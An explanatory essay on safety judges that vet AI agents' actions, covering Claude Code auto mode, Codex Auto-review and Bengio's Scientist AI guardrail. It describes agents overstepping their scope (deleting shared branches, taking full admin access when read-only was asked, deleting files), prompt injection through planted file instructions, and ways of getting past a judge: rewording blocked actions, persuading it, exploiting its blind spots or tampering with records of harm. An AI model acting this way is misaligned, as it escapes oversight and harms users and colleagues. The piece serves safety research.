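# Asking "Is This Action Safe?": Safety Judges as the Core of AI Alignment

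## How an alignment scheme built on a safety judge works

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want and keeping them from doing harm. Many of these systems now act as agents, pursuing a user's goal over many steps, such as running commands on a computer, sending email or paying bills. In one family of safety proposals, a second system checks every action before it takes effect. It receives a description of the action and answers some version of the question "is this action safe?" If the answer is no, the action does not run. Engineers call this second system a guardrail, a safety classifier or a grader, and the word *judge* covers all of these.

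Safety judges already check commercial coding agents' actions before they run, for instance in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. Their role there is modest, but some researchers have proposed a much larger one, in which the judge would be the main safeguard against a powerful agent causing harm. Both roles rely on the same mechanism.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and copies often exist both on the programmer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's judge would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and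 the user may have meant only the local copies.

Nobody in the story is malicious, and the command is ordinary. The difficulty is working out the *authorisation scope*, the set of things the user has permitted the agent to act on, whether the user stated it or only meant it. The user clearly authorised some deletion, but it is unclear from the wording whether that permission covers the shared server.

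### From proposal to verdict

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes the cycle formally. At each step *t*, the agent uses the record of what has happened so far to propose an action, *a<sub>t</sub>*. The proposal goes to the judge before it reaches the computer, and the agent continues only after the judge responds. The judge also receives the user's task, the field of work (such as code hosting), the record of earlier actions and their results, and a short note on the user's attitude to risk.

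Other designs give the judge less information, or different information. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests judges for agents that operate a desktop computer. The judge receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, but not the history. In the branch example, a judge given only the words "clean up old branches" and a delete command has to guess whether a branch is abandoned or a colleague's current project. The server's list of branches, with dates and owners, would give it some basis for telling the two apart.

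The judge then turns the description into a score and compares the score with a *threshold*, the point at which the verdict changes from approve to block. In the design of Chen and colleagues the judge assigns probabilities to three answers: execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" is the most probable, the judge blocks the action. Otherwise it computes

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and the action runs if q is at least as high as the threshold. If q falls short, the system puts a question to a person. Suppose the judge gives the branch deletion 0.55 for execute, 0.35 for ask and 0.10 for refuse. Then q is about 0.61. With the threshold at 0.5 the branches disappear, and with the threshold at 0.7 the user gets a question first. The operator can move that setting without retraining the judge, which suits a health-records system and a personal scratchpad that need different degrees of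 caution.

Many judges score danger instead of safety, and the system blocks actions with high scores. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) refines this by comparing the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. The judge estimates the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) in each case, and the system withholds its output when the log-odds for acting exceed those for holding back by more than a set amount. Withholding can trigger a fallback that the designers consider safe.

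After a block, the agent can usually try again, which makes a judge tolerable to work with. In OSGUARD, the judge briefly explains its decision and the agent may revise its proposal twice. If the judge approves none of the three attempts, the run ends. Anthropic's system also returns the reason for a denial, and it hands over to a human after repeated denials. After a refusal, the agent with the branches might offer to delete only the local copies, which is the desired outcome. It might also propose the same deletion in another form, and each retry gives it another chance of approval.

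Handing every doubtful case to a person carries its own risk. Chen and colleagues warn that routine interruptions train users to approve even the most important alerts without careful review.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict on a single action has four possible outcomes.

| | Judge approves | Judge blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action: deleting the user's own finished local branches | The work goes on | False block: the user waits, or the agent retries for nothing |
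| Unsafe action: deleting colleagues' unfinished branches on the server | Miss: the colleagues lose their work | The judge prevents the harm |

The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of unsafe actions that the judge approves. The *false-block rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe actions that it blocks. Because the two rates have different denominators, overall accuracy is a poor guide to the judge's performance. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them unsafe, to a judge with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. The judge approves two unsafe actions and blocks about ten safe ones, so its accuracy is almost 99%. A judge that approved every action would still be 98% accurate, even though all 20 unsafe actions would run.

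Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A judge that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but is useless, as Daniel Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a classifier to keep new injuries out of machine-written stories, and for that reason it also measured how much the filtering hurt the quality of the writing. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, showed the opposite imbalance when Chen and colleagues tested it as a judge. It asked questions about only 3.7% of the actions it should simply have run, but it ran more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

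Both rates hold only for the kind of cases they were measured on. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a judge was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use, and its effect can be large. DeAction, a judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 84% accuracy on its developers' own benchmark but 58% when Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran it on theirs. Their test requires a choice among three labels (allowed, unrelated and unsafe), which may explain part of the drop, but real deployments also pose questions that the designers of the first benchmark did not choose.

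### Rules, classifiers and policy readers

The simplest judge is a set of fixed rules. A program compares the action with a list of patterns and approves or blocks whatever matches. Anthropic uses such a list to let through file reads and text searches, which cannot change anything. Rules are fast and predictable, and anyone can inspect them. A rule could forbid all deletions on shared servers, but it would also block legitimate ones, and matching patterns in the command cannot determine what the user meant by "clean up". *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for checking each action of an agent, reserves its model-based judge for threats that rules cannot decide. It reports that on familiar cases the model alone is no better than the rules at giving exactly the right verdict.

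A trained classifier judges an input by how closely it resembles examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. Training adjusts the classifier on thousands of these examples until its scores reproduce the labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the labels. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but it must be retrained whenever the policy changes. Its scores are also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, a weakness that *AgentTrust* attributes to several widely used classifiers.

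The third kind is a language model that applies a written policy. It receives the policy and the action, reasons about how the policy applies to the action, and outputs a conclusion. Developers can revise the policy by editing its text. OpenAI, which released two models of this type, acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

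Developers combine small classifiers with slower, more careful models. OpenAI, for example, runs small classifiers over everything in sensitive areas such as biology and sends what they flag to a slower model. This saves money, but it makes safety depend heavily on the classifiers, because the slower model never examines what they let through.

### Filter, training signal, search objective

The same judge can serve three purposes, and the risks differ.

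A safety judge used as a filter checks a finished agent's actions while the agent runs. Ziegler's team did this with its story generator, which sampled continuations until the classifier accepted one. The team did not train the generator to pass the classifier. As long as the agent's proposals don't depend on the judge, the judge's miss rate on a well-chosen test is a fair estimate of how often it will miss unsafe actions in use. The main dangers are ordinary error and distribution shift.

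When the judge is used as a training signal, it scores the agent's attempts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained language models against a commercial judge named Jev. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a reward that combined the judge's score with a term for helpfulness cut the success rate of attacks in a standard test of harmful requests from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. The harm that the judge confidently passed as safe also shrank in all 11 runs, but usually more slowly than the harm it caught, so the remaining harm was concentrated in the kinds the judge misses.

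For example, a model might produce 100 harmful outputs before training, of which the judge misses 20, and ten after training, of which the judge misses six. Training has reduced the number of undetected harmful outputs from 20 to six, but the judge's miss rate has risen from 20% to 60%. Anyone who now uses the same judge as a filter and relies on the old miss rate will greatly overestimate the share of harmful outputs it catches.

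A planner generates many candidate plans and keeps the best, using the judge's score either as the quantity to maximise or as a condition every plan must meet while it maximises something else. An exceptionally high score may indicate an exceptionally safe plan or a mistake by the judge, and a more extensive search can reach more of these mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same effect in planners that rely on a learned model of the world, which discover "false treasures" that exist in the model but not in reality. The paper also warns of loopholes when a goal is hard to satisfy together with the safety specification. A planner told to delete branches while keeping the judge's score high would reject the plain delete command, which scores badly, and favour anything that has the same effect and scores better. Designs in which the agent's only aim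 is a high score are called grader-optimisation.

These uses overlap. A filter that allows retries is a weak form of search, because it keeps whichever attempt passes. If a developer trains an agent on a judge's scores and then filters its actions with the same judge, the filter is a less independent check.

### Core or layer

How much the judge matters depends on what else keeps the agent safe. When a judge is one *layer*, the agent is mostly trustworthy and the judge catches some of its errors. Anthropic's system works this way. The company lists four reasons why an agent might act dangerously: it takes more initiative than the user would approve, it misjudges what an action will affect, planted instructions hijack it, or it has aims of its own. Anthropic tuned its judge to the first two. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human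 oversight*, state that OpenAI's reviewer is neither a guarantee of security nor a mechanism against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that safeguards should be stacked because every alignment technique may fail under some conditions.

When a judge is the *core* of an alignment scheme, safety depends on its verdicts, whatever the agent's own aims. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this approach. It studies a system that rejects any candidate action whose probability of harm is too high, as a step towards AI that is safe by design. But even advocates of strong judges hesitate to rely on one to make an arbitrary agent safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls its judge a second layer, leaves open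 whether it would suffice against an agent that hides its goals, and suggests that stronger guarantees would also require constraints on the agent.

Judging an agent of unknown aims differs in kind from judging a well-behaved one. The share of an agent's proposals that are unsafe and run anyway is *u* × *m*, where *u* is the share that are unsafe and *m* is the judge's miss rate. If a well-behaved agent proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 actions and the judge misses one unsafe action in ten, one proposal in 10,000 is unsafe and runs anyway. Most of that safety comes from the agent's good behaviour. With an agent of unknown aims, *u* could be anything up to 1, and *m* is no longer fixed, because the agent chooses which unsafe actions the judge has to assess. A test on a fixed set of examples does not measure the miss rate on the actions such an agent would choose.

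The scheme depends on whether a judge's miss rate can be low enough for its verdicts alone to keep people safe when an agent with unknown aims chooses which actions to propose. The judge must also approve enough actions for the agent to be useful.

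## Why a judge might be enough, and the proposals that rely on one

The case for relying on a judge starts from the common observation that recognising a bad action is often easier than producing a good one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 is quick. A safety judge may have a similar advantage. The agent that cleans up old branches has to understand the project, identify the old branches and write a command that deletes them, while its judge only has to recognise that the command reaches a server other people use.

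If this holds in general, a judge can be less capable than the agent it checks, and people could use systems they fully understand to supervise systems they don't. A reliable judge would also compensate for an agent's lack of skill. Suppose only one proposal in five is good, but the judge always recognises the good ones. If the agent makes ten independent proposals, the judge has a 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, chance of finding at least one good one.

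Some failures are easier to recognize than to produce. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for building agents that follow their users' intentions, mentions agents that exploit a bug in their simulator. An agent may need a great many attempts to find such a bug, but a person watching the result can often tell at once that the behavior is unwanted.

The judge's task is also narrower than certifying the whole agent. An agent could meet far too many inputs for anyone to test them all. In their 2024 work on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues therefore check each action when the agent proposes it, since assessing the safety of one answer to one question is more likely to be tractable. A judge can also block any action it doesn't understand. This makes the agent less useful, but the judge's lack of understanding need not lead to harm.

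The comparison with factoring also shows a weakness in the argument. The two factors are easy to check because they contain everything the checker needs. An action does not come with a proof that it is harmless, so to be sure, a judge has to rule out every way it might do damage, including ways that the agent has found and the judge has not. The argument is therefore much more convincing when the harm is plain from the description of the action than when an agent selects actions whose harm is hard to see.

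### Models that can tell good from bad

A judge also has to know what counts as bad, and for a long time this looked like a serious obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrated the problem with a story. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a genie to move her away from the building's centre, and the genie throws her out. The person also wanted her alive and unburned but didn't say so. A complete list of such unspoken conditions would be very long, and a machine missing even one might do something terrible while satisfying the rest.

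Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made this obstacle look much smaller. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. He thought developers could soon describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the answer as an adequate substitute for human judgement.

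Barnett distinguishes this from the weaker claim that the model understands human values, since an AI might understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its assessments openly, in a form that another program could use. Barnett measures success against an ordinary person's judgement because the wish story also concerns ordinary judgements. A person needs no special moral insight to see that throwing someone out of a building is a bad rescue. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes or that alignment as a whole is easy.

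The function Barnett describes is close to what a safety judge computes. Instead of writing down everything people value, developers could ask a model that has already learned much of it from human writing. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the claim that a model can handle ordinary moral questions is better supported now than in 2023.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which actions people would approve of. The hard part was getting the right values into an AI's preferences. Complex values make that harder because there is more to put in, but a model can predict human judgements well without having them as goals. Yudkowsky compared the progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but don't solve the main problem. Barnett answered that this missed the point, since he had explicitly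 denied in the post that MIRI thought AI would fail to understand people. The post was about the separate difficulty of writing down a usable function.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that training can give an AI accurate knowledge without giving it good preferences. False beliefs tend to make an AI worse at its tasks, so training corrects them, but indifference to human welfare need not make it worse at astrophysics or economics. Another commenter objected that developers can penalise bad preferences too, by rewarding good behaviour across a large share of the training examples. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that developers train to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe but that actually wants to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that acting like a diamond maximiser serves its own goal, training would reward it just as it would reward an AI with the intended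 goal.

A judge partly avoids this objection, because what the agent wants matters less if the judge blocks every harmful action. Bensinger doubted that access to good moral answers is enough, and pointed out that a program could just as well call a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Commenters replied that a person on the phone would lack context and think more slowly than the AI, while a model built into the system could share its information and follow its reasoning. That reply applies to a safety judge only if the judge receives the context and can keep up with the agent.

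Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, raised the objection that bears most directly on judges. Soares argued that the difficulty lies in finding concepts that remain good guides when a very powerful system optimises for them, which even ordinary people cannot do directly. Knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour when the car has a flat tyre was never the hard part. As a test, Soares proposed training a model only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. An indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want after careful reflection, would be some evidence of the relevant ability. Both sides accept that models answer ordinary moral questions well. They disagree over whether that is enough, which depends largely on how far an agent will take the judge beyond such questions.

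### Agents that act on predicted approval

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In a later version, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider the action good on reflection.

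Hugh never sees most actions. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate them and acts on those predictions, so the judgement is part of Arthur's own decision procedure and there is no separate check before an action runs. Arthur searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, which makes the design a case of the planner described earlier.

Christiano wanted to avoid building agents that pursue a goal. An agent that maximises some feature of the future needs a goal that stays correct whatever the future contains, and to check that goal, an overseer would have to evaluate the whole future. Rating the next action is much easier. The design also fixes fewer decisions in advance. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal, or a flawed way of weighing evidence, may never correct the mistake by itself, whereas Arthur will change its own design if Hugh would approve.

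Small mistakes should also do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless assistant, but it does not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values against his wishes, as an agent with a slightly wrong goal might. Hugh therefore has a good chance of noticing the problem and fixing it.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh considers good, even when it could find better ones. To address this, Christiano proposes starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together. This works only if each overseer can recognise improvements to both the overseer and the agent.

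Everything therefore depends on the rating, and a rating that looks sensible can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses despite the risk. Ratings that reflect the stakes prevent this. If Hugh would give 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a crossing that ends in collapse and 0.995 to the detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

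Hugh may also rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that maximises ratings might find and take such actions. Christiano's answer is to apply approval to Arthur's internal steps as well, so that Arthur does not look for errors in Hugh's ratings unless Hugh would approve of the search. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has objected that optimising for ratings creates pressure to find those errors. More reflection does not fully solve the problem either. Christiano worried that very long deliberation could change a person's priorities in strange ways, and he preferred something like a few hours of thought under normal conditions. The design removes the need to specify a goal, but it requires ratings that remain sound for the actions the agent actually considers.

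### A guardrail that weighs theories of the world

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 replaces the overseer's rating with an estimate of the probability of harm. Its judge does not commit to one account of how the world works. It considers many *theories*, each of which predicts what will follow from an action, and gives each a *posterior*, the probability that the theory is true given the data so far. The posterior is proportional to

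P(theory) × P(data | theory)

where the first term is the theory's *prior*, its probability before any data, and the second is the probability that the theory assigned to the data that actually appeared. Theories that predicted the data well gain weight at the expense of those that did not.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a committee to explain the need for caution. Its members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm, that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's. The guardrail also uses the highest estimate, but it leaves out theories that are too implausible.

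In the branch example, the judge might consider three theories about the branches that the agent wants to delete.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| They hold the user's own finished work | 0.90 | 0 |
| They hold shared work, with a backup that may be incomplete | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| They hold colleagues' current work, with no backup | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm, with each theory weighted by its posterior, is

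0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0135

so a judge with a threshold of 2% approves the deletion. Now suppose the judge takes the worst case over all theories that are at least 5% as probable as the leading one. The cut-off is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, which keeps the second theory and drops the third. The worst case is 0.05, and the judge blocks the deletion.

Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different rule. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total of posteriors up to and including it. With α at 0.05, the result here is the same, because the second theory makes up about 9% of its running total and the third only 1%. With α at 0.01, the third theory is also kept, and the estimate jumps from 0.05 to 0.9. The judge's verdict can therefore depend heavily on how improbable a theory must be for the judge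 to ignore it.

### What the proofs and the experiment established

Bengio and colleagues prove two main guarantees. One applies when the data are independent draws from an unchanging source. In that case, the judge multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of the probability of harm. In the branch example the products are 0, 0.0045 and 0.009, so the judge would select the third theory and put the risk at 0.9.

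With enough data, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable one. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm, so the judge's estimate cannot fall below the true risk. The theorem does not establish how much data this takes. The theorem also fits an agent poorly, because an agent's actions change what it observes next.

The other guarantee does not require independent data. It works because evidence seldom leads a Bayesian judge to give the true theory far too little weight. For any number δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior of 0.2, for example, the chance that its posterior ever drops below 0.02 is at most 10%. The running total never exceeds 1, so any theory whose posterior is above α belongs to the plausible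 set. If α is just under 0.02, the set therefore contains the true theory at every step with a probability of at least 90%. While the set contains the true theory, the worst-case risk over the set is at least as high as the true risk.

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the judge's list of candidates with a prior above zero, and that the judge calculates the posteriors correctly. It also requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, and nobody knows that prior. For 90% assurance (δ = 0.1) with α at 0.05, as in the branch example, the prior would have to exceed 0.5. A theory detailed enough to describe a company's servers and staff would have a far smaller prior. The guarantee would then require an α so small that the judge would have to take almost every alarming theory into account.

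The experiment used a small artificial world called the "exploding bandit". At each of up to 25 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. The agent had to infer from the rewards it received which features affected an action's average reward. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the episode, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with safety, as pursuing profit sometimes does. With ten features, there were 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, candidate theories about which ones counted, few enough for a computer to handle easily.

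Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails. One that had access to the true theory almost eliminated explosions at strict thresholds. At a threshold of 10%, explosions were common even with this guardrail, because an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of causing at least one. A guardrail that used the plain average over theories prevented all explosions at strict thresholds and allowed many at looser ones, and the agent generally earned less reward under it.

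The cautious guardrail's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The agent started with equal belief in all 1,024 candidates, so 90% assurance from the theorem would require α to be below about 0.0001, near the end of the range where the guardrail rejects almost every action.

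At large values of α, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, where errors matter most. It overestimated the risk of most actions, but those actions were less dangerous.

The 2024 work also considers an agent that tampers with the records of harm. Two theories could agree on everything except whether the harm variable means harm that has occurred or harm that the system has recorded. While the recording works, no data can distinguish them. Before any tampering, a sufficiently cautious set of theories is likely to contain both, and the judge can block the tampering if the correct theory classes it as harmful. The judge has to block the first attempt, because after the agent tampers with the recording, new data will favour the recorded-harm theory, which is wrong.

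### What the guardrail still lacks

Bengio and colleagues list six unsolved problems. The judge may be far too cautious, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help. Posteriors over realistic theories are far too hard to compute directly, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate them. The judge also has to search for a cautious theory each time it checks an action, which is itself a difficult optimisation problem.

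A complete theory of a real situation would be too large to handle, so the judge would need bounds that work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong. Somebody also has to define harm. The mathematics treats it as a variable with two values, harm or no harm, and assumes that a source of data about it exists. Bengio and colleagues would like the judge to start from a description in ordinary language and consider several interpretations of it at once, but they leave the method to future work.

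The last problem is approximation error. Any learned estimate will be imperfect, and they ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The theorems bound the risk only under ideal calculation, so they don't cover a capable agent that searches for cases where the estimate is too low.

### Scientist AI

Even a perfect method for estimating harm would not help if the judge misreported its estimates. A judge must be very capable to assess a powerful agent, and if developers train it in the usual way, it may acquire goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the Scientist AI proposal, proposes avoiding this with a system designed to understand the world without having goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and the other answers questions by calculating probabilities from those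 theories. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the harm an agent's proposed actions might cause.

Under the 2025 proposal, such a system should become safer as developers give it more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. The proposal also addresses predictions that can influence events, such as a forecast that affects an election. The system could predict what would happen if it did not exist, or a second copy could check whether releasing the forecast would do harm.

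Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The organisation objects to developers training today's assistants to please people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches a model to care about the consequences of its own outputs, which can lead to flattery and to goals nobody intended.

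LawZero's 2026 safety case concerns the Predictor, the part of the system that outputs probabilities. Training starts with a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation, which separates facts from claims. If a note in a software project reads "this branch is abandoned", the training data would record as fact only that someone wrote this. Whether the branch is abandoned would remain uncertain, with a probability attached. The Predictor can then learn that people make false or self-serving claims without itself adopting those claims or the goals behind them.

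The other main requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that training must never favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rules out rewarding it for user approval or for preventing harm. For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, which the Predictor assesses before giving its final probability. Any planning or tool use takes place in separate, inspectable code, and the Predictor checks what that code proposes.

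The next step in the safety case is that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a serious harm and get past its own guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. For example, if a disaster required 20 particular estimates all to be too low, and each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being too low, the chance of all 20 being too low would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>. The actual argument is less simple, but it also rests on harmful patterns being a tiny fraction of all possible patterns and on nothing in the training pushing towards them. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor under assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous Predictors are. An overlooked push towards harmful patterns, or a common cause behind many errors, would weaken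 the conclusion.

The proof addresses the risk that a judge has hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also measure danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the available data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor can give a low estimate of harm and the action can go ahead. An agent could exploit such gaps even if the judge is honest. A separate objection to using Scientist AI as a guardrail comes from cryptography. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and notes that it does not by itself establish the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

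The practical work is less advanced than the theory. The safety case sets requirements for contextualisation but provides no finished algorithm, and it proposes experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero has also published experiments on existing models. In one, its researchers and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that the models could detect and locate the disturbance, often perfectly. This result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the experiment did not measure how well a Scientist AI would block harmful actions.

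In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) intends to use to train and evaluate the core components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. In November 2026 Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

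## Two safety judges in everyday use

LawZero's guardrail is still in development, but programmers already use simpler judges every day. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, and a month later OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent, Codex. Each judge is a language model that applies a written policy, replacing a person who used to read the agent's risky commands and click "approve" or "deny".

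### Approval fatigue

People were not doing this job very carefully. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97.1% over one week for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual commands. This may mean that users review commands less carefully, but it does not prove it, because most commands are harmless and people reject plans for many reasons besides safety. Anthropic also observes the *approval fatigue* that Chen and colleagues warned about, in which users pay less attention to each prompt as the prompts add up.

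Other users avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as approving everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done the same.

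For many users, then, the alternative to a judge is approving actions without paying attention, or having no check at all. In July OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this was most common when users gave Codex full access without Auto-review or other protections (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Which actions auto mode judges

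Many of Claude Code's actions skip the judge. The agent can read files, search text, and edit most files inside the project folder without review, because version control records every edit and the user can inspect them later. The user's own rules also apply before the judge, so if the user has allowed the agent to run the project's tests, it can run them without review. Auto mode suspends broader permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.

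Nearly everything else goes to the judge, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that even a narrow permission can let through a destructive option the user did not foresee. To avoid this, users can send almost all shell commands to the judge, but each command then has to wait for a verdict.

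The judge works in two stages. In the fast first stage, the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the same model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step before making the final decision. The second stage therefore cannot stop an action that the first stage allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in March, and Claude Sonnet 5 is now the default.

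### Rules, exceptions and consent

In March the judge's policy had more than 20 block rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on systems that other people use. The list in Anthropic's current documentation has more than 40 entries, some very specific. One blocks the agent from merging a code change that no human has approved. Another blocks a forced deletion when the judge cannot determine which files the command would delete.

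Exceptions permit actions that a rule would otherwise block, such as installing software the project already lists as required. Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. In March, the judge blocked changes sent directly to a project's main branch, the version that colleagues normally build on. The current defaults allow such changes, though the judge still checks what they contain.

A few rules are absolute. The built-in one forbids sending private data to outside destinations, and neither an exception nor the user's consent can override it inside auto mode. Consent can override most other rules, but only if the user directly and specifically describes the action. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. That permission covers one action unless the user says it also covers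 future actions of the same kind.

This strictness is meant to catch agents that exceed a reasonable request. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The judge blocked the command because the role went far beyond the request.

Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the judge should block the agent from sending changes to the server until the user lifts the restriction. The judge finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at every check, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

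### What Anthropic hides from the judge

In auto mode, the judge receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands.

Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent might use them to persuade the judge to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It removes the results because a file or web page can contain planted instructions, an attack known as *prompt injection*. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a website. The judge never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask for the upload.

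The drawback is that the judge lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. In the branch example, the judge also wouldn't see the server's list of dates and owners.

Anthropic tested the judge with other inputs. When the judge also received the agent's explanations and the command results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, which go further than the user would approve. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

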